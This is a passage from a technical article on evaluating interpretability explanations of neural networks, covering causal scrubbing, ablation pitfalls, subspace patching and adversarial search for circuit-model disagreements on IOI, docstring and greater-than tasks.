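A natural algorithm for this task reads the string from right to left, adding one for each ")" and subtracting one for each "(". The string is balanced if the total ends at zero (the count test) and never drops below zero on the way (the horizon test). The researchers thought that the model does something similar, but with proportions instead of totals. At each position, a head in the first layer supposedly works out what share of the brackets from there to the end are open. They divided the rest of the explanation into three claims:

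1. Two later heads carry the result of the count test, along with a check that the first bracket is open. Another head, in the last layer, carries the result of the horizon test. Nothing else contributes directly to the answer.
2. The two count heads get their result from the first-layer head's output at the first bracket, and from whether that bracket is open.
3. The horizon head combines a separate result from each position in the string.

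The experiment testing the claim about the three heads replaced each count head's output with its output on a random string that had the same count test result as the original. It replaced the horizon head's output in the same way, using a string with the same horizon test result. Everything else that contributes directly to the answer came from an unrelated string. The explanation recovered 93% of the loss, compared with 88% for an earlier version that left out the check on the first bracket. That check matters for strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of open and closed brackets but start with a closed one.

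Redwood Research reported that adding the other claims lowered the score to 88% for claims 1 and 2, 84% for claims 1 and 3, and 72% for all three. More specific claims permit more swaps, and the full explanation combined activations from up to 51 strings in a single run. Forty-two of those strings fed the horizon head, which is especially fragile because a false alarm at one position can be enough to make it signal "unbalanced". One source of false alarms was that the first-layer head also attends slightly to brackets before the current position. Accounting for this raised the score for claims 1 and 3 from 77% to 84%.

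### Why 72% can flatter

In this dataset, 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.573. The full explanation's scrubbed loss was 1.22, more than twice as high.

The scale hides this because the original model is so confident. With shuffled answers it is wrong 39% of the time, and each mistake adds about 11 to the loss, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. This makes *L*(random) 4.30, so high that almost anything scores well by comparison. Even the constant guess recovers 87% of the loss.

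Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that even a poor explanation can score close to 100% when a network is usually right with high confidence. They suggest measuring from the loss of a constant guess instead. The last column of this table applies their suggestion to the bracket results:

| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered (zero = shuffled answers) | Loss recovered (zero = constant guess) |
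|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| None (constant guess) | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |

Only the claim about the three heads clearly beats the constant guess. Claims 1 and 2 beat it by about one standard error.

The researchers acknowledged that they should have included this comparison, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. They argued that the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so its mistakes add far more to its loss than a cautious guesser's would. They expected that rescaling its outputs to be less confident would bring its loss well below 0.573. This was only a prediction, but the accuracy figures give it some support. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would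 be right 74% of the time. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant results without very extensive justification. The accuracy suggests that the explanation captures something real, but the 72% figure doesn't measure how much.

### Testing the standard account of induction

The second experiment tested the standard account of induction heads, which other researchers had published. As in the IOI circuit, the induction head attends to the position where a previous token head's record matches the current token. It then copies the token at that position to the output. For example, if a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the head predicts "ley" after a second "urs".

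This account implies that the induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the previous token head, and the information it copies only on the token at the position it attends to. The researchers tested these claims on web text, using two induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLPs. They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to be useful.

*L*(random) would have been a poor baseline here, because the rest of the model can predict a lot of text without the induction heads. The researchers therefore defined 0% as the loss when both induction heads' outputs come from an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% as the normal loss (0.160). These scores are not comparable with those for brackets.

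Tested separately, the claim about what the head copies recovered 90% of this difference, the claim about the key 79%, and the claim about the query 51%. Tested together they recovered only 35%. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how the researchers then revised the explanation:

| Version | What changed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple account | | 35% |
| Revision 1 | The induction heads also use what the other first-layer heads typically add at a position, ignoring how those heads' attention varies with context | 62% |
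| Revision 2 | Queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, so that longer matches count for more | 76% |
| Revision 3 | The previous token head, and three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, run without any swaps | 91% |
| Revision 4 | As in revision 2, but the three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Revision 5 | The previous token head can behave differently around certain tokens, such as quotation marks and "a" | 89% |

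The researchers preferred the fourth revision to the third, although the fourth scored lower. The third exempts four heads from swaps, which raises the score without explaining what the heads do, while the fourth makes a claim about three of them. A first-layer head gets almost the same information from attending to an earlier copy of "Democratic" as from attending to the current one, so treating the two as equivalent loses little.

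The low score for the simple account is a failure of completeness more than a refutation of the basic idea. The heads do match earlier tokens and copy what followed, but they use more information than the account mentions. Some of the researchers who first described induction heads were not far off when asked to guess the scores in advance. (How these heads work is also a separate question from whether they are responsible for in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.)

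### Path patching

Most of the induction experiments used only one of the two kinds of swap. Their explanations listed which connections matter, but included no claim that any two activations along those connections are equivalent. This makes the experiments close to path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. In path patching, the tester lists the paths from input to output that supposedly matter. Those paths receive the original input and all the others receive a second input, so each run needs only two inputs. Path patching therefore takes less computation, but it tests only where a behavior happens, not what each part computes.

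Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues retested the induction explanation on a stricter metric. Causal scrubbing averages the loss over all inputs before comparing it with the original model's average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For instance, in a text that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival, the original model predicts "Folk" again after the second "Newport". A model with damaged induction heads gives "Folk" less probability, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower, which offsets some of the increase in loss elsewhere. The retest instead took the absolute difference in loss at every token and averaged those differences.

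On this metric the simple account explained 28.2% of the effect, and adding more paths raised this to 55.2%. The researchers then looked at individual tokens where the explanation did badly. They concluded that one of the two heads also does what they call parroting, a cruder behavior that raises the probability of words that have already appeared, whatever came before them. Adding the paths needed for parroting brought the score to 73.5%. These scores are lower than the earlier 35% and 86% partly because the metric is stricter and partly because the retest covered all tokens, not only those where induction tends to help.

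### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. The usual test is the interchange intervention that Sutter and colleagues used, which makes corresponding swaps in the network and the algorithm. Causal scrubbing intervenes only on the network and uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable.

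In the three-number example, an interchange intervention could run the model on (8, 1, 7) but replace A's output with its output on (2, 5, 5). The algorithm's answer changes to "no", because neither 2 nor 1 is above 3, and the researcher checks whether the model's answer changes too. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, since 8 and 2 are on opposite sides of 3. It makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged. One of its developers defended this choice by arguing that a swap meant to change the behavior may push the model far outside its normal range, where even a correct explanation could fail.

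Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023), who compared these methods, point out that because of this restriction, causal scrubbing always accepts an "explanation" that copies every node of the network and treats all the information in it as important. Such an explanation permits no swaps, so the network's behavior can't change. Interchange interventions can reject it. But causal scrubbing sometimes rejects explanations that interchange interventions accept, because it gives each path its own copy of a node and can therefore combine more inputs in one run.

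Both tests can also penalize slightly inexact explanations too heavily. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and an explanation that describes the same calculation with less precise numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, but the rounding errors grow until the explanation's final answer is unrelated to the network's. Both tests would then score the explanation as completely wrong.

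### How researchers have used it since

Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results. Causal scrubbing showed that induction heads are more complicated than many people had claimed, and it gave mediocre scores for the IOI circuit. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months later, partly because of these results, and Shlegeris came to believe that highly faithful explanations of realistic models are infeasible.

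Few researchers have built on causal scrubbing. Shlegeris suggested this is because it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes people's explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. Chan agreed that the low scores were part of the reason, but replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models. Using a separate implementation, Chan had tested a published explanation of how a small network does modular addition and found that it held up "quite well". Other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Some explanations do pass the test, then, although the clearest passes are on networks far simpler than a language model.

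Resampling ablation, one component of causal scrubbing, has spread more widely than the full method. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making it a common alternative to mean ablation.

Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. A co-author wrote a few months after publication that this was their biggest regret about the research. A score of 95% would suggest that an explanation was basically correct, but a score of 50% could mean that it was mostly right with minor factors missing, or too incomplete to be useful. The co-author proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

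High scores also need careful interpretation. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that causal scrubbing depends heavily on the proposed explanation and can mistake one feature for another that is correlated with it. This happened with the bracket classifier, where the count test without the check on the first bracket recovered 88% of the loss. It was impossible to tell from that score alone that a condition was missing. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) explains that two extensionally equivalent explanations can both get a perfect score.

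## Why ablation tests can accept false explanations

A perfect score in causal scrubbing means only that the permitted swaps left the average loss unchanged. Redwood Research acknowledged from the start that a perfect score does not rule out every incorrect explanation. Wrong explanations can pass in several ways, most of which also affect other ablation tests.

### Errors that cancel

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings they already knew. It often worked well. For a program that adds four digits from left to right, they scored 24 explanations, one for each possible order of the digits. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the error, because the program adds those two together first. Other changes did raise it, and explanations that got more of the order wrong scored worse.

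They also found false explanations that passed. In the simplest case, the input is two bits and the correct answer is their XOR. The model gets this wrong half the time because it just returns the first bit. The false explanation is that it returns the second bit, so any two inputs with the same second bit count as interchangeable. For example, the tester may run the model on 10 in place of 00. The error is the absolute difference between the model's output and the correct answer:

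| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Error before swaps | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the first bit random, so the model's output becomes a coin flip. It does worse on the two inputs it used to get right and better on the two it used to get wrong, and the average stays at 0.5. (Shuffled answers also give 0.5 here, so the loss recovered is strictly zero divided by zero.)

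In the other example the model does much better than chance. The input is three digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of all four numbers. The model always answers 2 too high, so its error is 2.0. The false explanation is that the model ignores the last number. On [4, 9, 6, 1] the correct answer is 20 and the model outputs 22. If a swap changes the last number to −1, the model outputs 20, which happens to be correct. On [4, 9, 6, −1] the correct answer is 18, and a swap to 1 makes the model output 22, an error of 4. Half of all swaps change nothing, a quarter lower the error to 0 and a quarter raise it to 4, so the average error is still 2.0. Shuffled answers give an error of 6.0, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

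Cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because the swaps then have more room to improve its answers. Examining each input separately keeps effects on different inputs from cancelling. In the XOR case, the average error changes by 0.5 on every input, and in the sum case by 1, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' metric, which averages absolute differences, would catch both. Comparing the output of every swapped run with the model's original output is stricter still, because two swaps on the same input can also have opposite effects.

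Redwood Research used the average anyway because an explanation that has to reproduce every output also has to reproduce the model's noise. By that standard, one would have to explain an untrained network's outputs in detail, even though the network does nothing interesting. This defense is fair if the claim is only about average performance on one dataset. It is weaker if someone wants to predict the model's behavior on other inputs, since effects that cancel on one dataset may not cancel on another.

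A false explanation can also raise the score by giving the model information it doesn't have. Redwood Research describes a game in which the model is asked to guess a bit it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points. Its best policy is to guess in easy rounds and abstain in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average.

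Suppose someone proposes that the model guesses in easy rounds but knows the right answer in hard ones. This explanation lets us swap a hard round whose answer is 1 with any round where it implies an output of 1. Half of those are hard rounds, where the model abstains, and half are easy rounds where the model happened to guess 1. Swapping in one of the easy rounds earns 10 points, so hard rounds now average 5 points. The easy-round average falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the overall average rises to about 2.6. A score that far above the model's own is an obvious warning, but a smaller gain of this kind could hide a failure elsewhere in the explanation.

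### Explanations that permit the same swaps

Looking at individual inputs doesn't help distinguish two explanations that are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. One of Scheurer and colleagues' programs takes two digits from 1 to 9, *a* and *b*, and checks whether 1/*a* is less than 1/*b*. The proposed explanation is that the program checks whether *a* is greater than *b*. The two checks always agree on these digits, so the explanation passes with zero error even though it leaves out the two reciprocals that the program computes.

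Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The explanation is correct if it means only that this part of the program determines which digit is larger, but it is wrong about the steps. It also fails outside the domain. For example, when *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, *a* is greater than *b*, but 1/*a* is not less than 1/*b*.

One remedy is to break the explanation into smaller steps and match each to its own part of the network. If someone thinks a network sorts lists by quicksort, an explanation with the single step "sort the list" would also pass the test on a network that uses mergesort. An explanation with a separate step for each stage of quicksort would permit swaps that break a mergesort network. The other remedy is to widen the domain until the rival explanations make different predictions.

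Features that always occur together in the data, like the doctors who were all men in Lee and colleagues' example, cause a similar problem. If the repeated name in every IOI test sentence is a man's and the other name is a woman's, "the model outputs the name that occurs once" permits exactly the same swaps as "the model outputs the woman's name". Both then get the same score until the tester adds a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name. (Wang and colleagues avoided this particular problem by choosing names at random.)

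### Missing parts that suppress the behavior

An explanation can also leave out parts of the network whose effects cancel out. A comment on Redwood Research's appendix gives the example of a model that computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*). Two parts produce the behavior and one suppresses it. An explanation that mentions only the first part gives the right output on every input, though it omits two thirds of the model.

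Whether causal scrubbing catches this depends on how it swaps the two missing parts. The standard algorithm takes the values of all of a node's unimportant inputs from the same random example, *r*. The missing parts then contribute sin(*r*) − sin(*r*) = 0, and the explanation passes perfectly. If the tester draws a separate example for each part, they contribute sin(*r*) − sin(*s*), which is usually not zero, and the explanation fails. Redwood Research considers both versions reasonable tests of slightly different claims. Drawing separate examples is stricter, but it also destroys correlations that the rest of the model may rely on.

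If an explanation splits one source of noise into two equal halves and the tester swaps them independently, the halves partly average out and the variance of the noise falls by half. The model then scores better in the test than it should, which can offset the loss from leaving a useful part out of the explanation.

The IOI circuit has suppressing parts too, its negative name movers, and the naive circuit scored better without them.

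### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Causal scrubbing chooses at random from the permitted swaps and averages the results. A stricter test would let an adversary choose the swaps that make the explanation look worst. In the XOR example, the adversary would always swap 00 with 10, which makes two right answers wrong. It would leave 01 and 11 alone because the model already gets them wrong. The error would then be 1 on every input, compared with 0.5 for random swaps. In the sum example, the adversary would change −1 to 1 but never 1 to −1, which raises the average error from 2 to 3.

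The difference is greatest when harmful swaps are rare. If one permitted swap in a thousand breaks the model's behavior, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and in a larger sample, such swaps would barely change the average. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate interchange intervention accuracy from random samples too, so this metric can miss the same failures.

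Redwood Research proposed a version of this idea that it credits mostly to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. In this version, the adversary adds claims to the explanation instead of picking individual swaps. The combined explanation permits a swap only if both the original explanation and the added claims permit it. If the added claims change the score considerably, the original explanation left out something that matters.

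In the guessing game, the adversary could add that it matters whether a round is easy or hard. Easy rounds can then no longer replace hard ones, and the score drops from 2.6 back to 0.25. In the sine example, the adversary could add the second part of the model, which gives sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*r*) and exposes the omission. In the XOR example, it could add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Only 00 and 10 are then interchangeable, and the average error rises to 0.75. This is less than the 1.0 that the adversary achieves by choosing each swap, because the swaps between 00 and 10 are still random.

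Adversarial testing can't distinguish extensionally equivalent explanations that permit the same swaps, since none of those swaps changes the output. It can also be too strict for claims that are only about averages. A technical problem arises when the adversary wants to rewrite the model's computation in a form incompatible with the original explanation. In 2022 Redwood Research reported that ARC had worked on this problem for a while without solving it. Redwood Research also guessed that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

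### Scores that depend on the ablation

The IOI circuit's score of 87% depends on many small choices about how to measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed these choices one at a time. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at particular words, but tested it by mean-ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. At the words that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference between the right and wrong names was larger in the circuit than in the full model. This is worrying because that version of the test fits the original claim best. Ablating at every word lowered the scores, as did resampling ablation. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

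Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's logit gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average gap by the model's, which gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences.

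Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation, so different results don't necessarily mean that one of these methods is wrong. They used a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries position information to an attention head. This information is the same at a given position in every text, so resampling leaves it intact and the connection seems unnecessary. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which removes the information.

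Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and concluded that none fully recovered the correct circuit. But the methods used resampling or approximations to it, while the "correct" circuit was the one for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablation type, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation is therefore part of the claim. For indirect object identification (IOI), zero ablation suits a circuit that is supposed to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that is only supposed to pick the right name, given that the model will output a name. Miller and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

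### Circuits in an altered context

Ablation changes the inputs to the parts of the model left in place. A circuit can therefore score well because it works with the replacement signals, even if it poorly describes what the model normally does. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They tested whether it gives the worse of two equal-sized circuits a higher faithfulness score.

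Their main experiment used four methods that search for circuits automatically, running each up to 30 times per task with different random choices. Four of the tasks came from language models with published circuits: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and the prediction of acronyms. Geng and colleagues scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model under resampling ablation. They then compared every pair of circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The table shows how often the score favored the circuit that did worse on new prompts:

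| Search method | How it chooses connections | Pairs in which the score favored the worse circuit | Average shortfall of the favored circuit in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | Uses a more elaborate gradient estimate | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | Tries removing connections in turn | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
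| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

"Worse" here means agreeing less often with the full model's answers. Geng and colleagues ran each circuit on 100 new prompts, again under resampling ablation, and counted how often its answer matched the model's, including when the model was wrong. (For greater-than, they counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year.) This measure assumes that a circuit that agrees with the model more often explains it better. Some evidence supports this assumption. In ten small models with known mechanisms, the correct circuits agreed with the model at least 97% of the time, and agreement generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit's parts with irrelevant ones. But the published docstring circuit agreed only 34% of the time, and several automatically found circuits agreed more often.

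The definition measures agreement under resampling, so context distortion can affect it too. It also considers only the top answer, while KL divergence compares all the probabilities, so the two measures can disagree without any distortion. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching the model's answers doesn't establish that a circuit is the real mechanism. The shortfalls in the table are also small. With 100 prompts, one point is one prompt, so some of these reversals are probably sampling noise.

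The larger failures came from other kinds of ablation. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made variants of the published circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. For greater-than, resampling favored the worse variant in 4.4% of pairs. Zero ablation did so in 53.4%, with an average shortfall of about 26 points, which is too large to be explained by noise.

To test whether the altered context was responsible, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They left both circuits as they were but restored some of the surrounding signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling ablation.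 In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

These results show that the context can determine which circuit scores better, but not how often it is the main cause of wrong rankings, because some reversals are likely to happen by chance with 50 attempts per pair. A useful control would be to run the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If it reversed most of those too, the figure of 96 would be much weaker evidence. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, which is why Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis and not as a new score. Isolating a circuit without disturbing its context is still an open problem, but a tester can at least check whether a ranking stays the same under a different ablation.

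### Dormant pathways

Some explanations concern only one direction in a layer's activations, such as one that supposedly encodes the position of the repeated name. To test such an explanation, researchers change the activation along that direction to match its value on another input and leave the rest alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can produce the predicted change in behavior through a route the model doesn't normally use.

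Their toy network turns an input *x* into three units with values (*x*, 0, *x*). It then adds twice the second unit to the third, so the output is *x*. Only the third unit contributes to this output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

The values of the first two units form a point on a plane, which is (1, 0) for *x* = 1 and (5, 0) for *x* = 5. Patching along the diagonal from the second input into the first moves (1, 0) diagonally until its coordinates add up to 5, as those of (5, 0) do. The result is (3, 2). The second unit is now 2, a value it never has on real inputs, and the network outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has changed the output exactly as if the diagonal carried the input, although neither unit normally affects the output.

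Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction to carry the position signal in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, a layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for IOI. Patching along this direction lowered the logit gap by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the gap. As a control, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, and they found a direction with an even stronger effect using a similar search.

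In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions would also reject genuine explanations. In the toy network, they removed the unreadable part of the third unit's direction and patched along what was left. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit kept just 20% of its effect, even though it alone produces the output.

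That figure depends on how the direction is scaled. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but Wu and colleagues did not rescale theirs after removing part of it. With the direction rescaled, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. But the misleading diagonal also passes, because this network has only one readable direction and both reduce to it. So the test can't distinguish the two here, and Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable on its own. Patching whole units can distinguish them, because replacing the first two units with (5, 0) leaves the output at 1, while replacing the third with 5 changes the output to 5.

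Wu and colleagues also questioned whether the GPT-2 result was strong enough to mislead anyone. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that the logit gap can halve without changing the answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal. If patching a single part removes half the gap, that part is important, and patching three like it would change the answer.

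In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect again depended on the unreadable part of each direction. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might only make the model give one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

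The two groups disagree less about where the position signal is. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, trained directions changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that one could describe the MLP as containing two position signals that normally cancel, and that there is no settled definition of the true explanation. They consider cancellation unlikely because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP between two heads that communicate. They advise looking for directions in the residual stream, since all information passing between layers at a given word has to go through it. The direction they found there lowered the logit gap by 141%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and by 128% after they removed the part that the name movers can't read.

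## Searching for inputs where a circuit and its model disagree

The IOI circuit matches its model on average but not on many individual sentences, so a natural next step is to search for the inputs on which the two differ most. Software engineers do something similar in differential testing, where they run two programs that should be equivalent and look for inputs that give different outputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces this method to a 1998 paper and lists neural-network versions from 2017 onwards.

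### Ranking the disagreements

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied the idea to the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. For each circuit, they:

1. sampled 1,000 inputs from the task and 1,000 replacement inputs (for IOI, sentences with three different names);
2. combined every input with every replacement, which gave a million pairs;
3. ran the circuit on each pair, with every connection outside the circuit carrying its value from the replacement;
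4. computed the KL divergence between the model's output on the original input and the circuit's output;
5. sorted the pairs by divergence and read the worst ones.

Cutting individual connections is stricter than ablating whole components, which is more common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that a component left whole can use connections that aren't part of the explanation.

The first three columns of this table show the results. The other three come from a second run, in which each replacement differed from its input only in ways that the circuits' discoverers had allowed. For IOI, each replacement kept the place and object but changed the names.

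| Circuit | Mean, all pairs mixed | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, matched pairs | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model gives its answer a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means a probability of about 1 in 170.

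The worst IOI input was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". Romantic objects were common among the worst cases. The sentences draw on eight objects, but of the ten worst pairs, four involved a kiss, two a necklace and four a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" again stood out in the highest percentiles, though some other combinations of object and place also did badly. They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones.

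However, ten cases can fit several patterns. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the replacement sentence contains only men's names. The matched run helps separate this gender pattern from the pattern in the objects. Its ten worst inputs include both men's and women's names as right answers, but eight of them involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, so the objects are the more promising explanation.

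For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement, a function with a parameter called `file`. In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", even though the original function had no such parameter. Some connection outside the circuit was evidently carrying the parameter name from the replacement to the output, which contradicts an explanation that calls those connections irrelevant.

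The greater-than circuit's top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst mixed pairs. Those pairs were the worst because they combine a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with a replacement year ending in 01, which leaves nearly a hundred. Any influence from the replacement then spreads probability over many wrong endings. On matched pairs, the worst disagreement was between two valid endings after 1520, where the model's top answer was "30" and the circuit's was "21". But a search for disagreeing outputs can't detect unnecessary parts, such as the many connections that Shi and colleagues could remove from this circuit.

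### Whether mixing all the pairs is fair

The IOI circuit's mean divergence is almost nine times higher with mixed pairs than with matched ones, so it matters a lot whether the mixed test is fair. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by pointing out that no step of the IOI algorithm uses the place or the object. If the explanation is right, a replacement with a different place and object should not increase the divergence. The replacements also follow the same templates as the inputs, so they contain nothing unusual.

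The defense works against the claim that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant to the output, but less well against the narrower claim that the circuit explains how the model picks the right one of two names. In eight of the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them", which naturally continues a replacement sentence in which a third person gives something to a couple. In these cases the circuit failed to output a name, rather than choosing the wrong one.

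In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats both the type of ablation and the way a tester picks the replacements as part of the claim. Mixed pairs therefore test a different claim from matched pairs.

The matched pairs provide the more damaging counterexamples, despite their lower divergences. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital and then "Steven gave a kiss to". The replacement keeps the kiss and the hospital but uses the names Jacob, Jose and Amber. The model's top answer is "Alicia", while the circuit strongly prefers "Steven". In all ten of the worst matched pairs in the paper's list, the circuit chose the repeated name, the mistake that the S-inhibition heads supposedly prevent.

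There is also reason to distrust the exact size of the mixed divergences. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer is the same name as the model's, yet the paper gives divergences above 13. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so any top answer has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is nearly certain of an answer and the circuit also ranks it first, the divergence can hardly exceed 10.8. The docstring list contains a similar conflict, but the matched lists do not. The answers and divergences therefore probably come from different calculations, and someone should rerun the calculations before relying on the figure of 14.64.

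### What a random sample can bound

The highest divergence in a sample may be lower than the highest across all possible inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a result that can be used to bound a percentile instead. If someone draws 1,282 pairs independently, the 1,231st smallest divergence is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with about 95% confidence.

To see why, call a pair "low" if its divergence is below the true 95th percentile. Each draw has a 95% chance of being low, whatever the shape of the distribution. The 1,231st smallest value is below the percentile only if at least 1,231 of the draws are low. On average 1,218 draws are low, with a standard deviation of about 8, so 1,231 or more are low only about 5% of the time. In general, the chance that the *k*th smallest of *n* draws is at least the true *p*th percentile is the chance that a binomial variable with *n*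 trials and success probability *p* is at most *k* − 1.

The margin between 95% and the rank one reads off (here 1,231 out of 1,282, or 96%) determines how many draws are necessary:

| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Margin | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 4 points | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 1 point | 1,282 |
| 95th | 99% | 1 point | 2,437 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.5 points | 1,049 |
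| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.05 points | 31,236 |

With 59 draws, the bound is the largest value in the sample. The chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%, so the bound is rarely too low, though with so few draws it may be far too high.

None of this limits the worst case. About 95% of pairs have a divergence no higher than the bound, but the remaining 5% could have a much higher one. If one pair in 10,000 breaks the circuit completely, the tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing such a pair. The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, and someone trying to exploit a safety system will not draw inputs at random.

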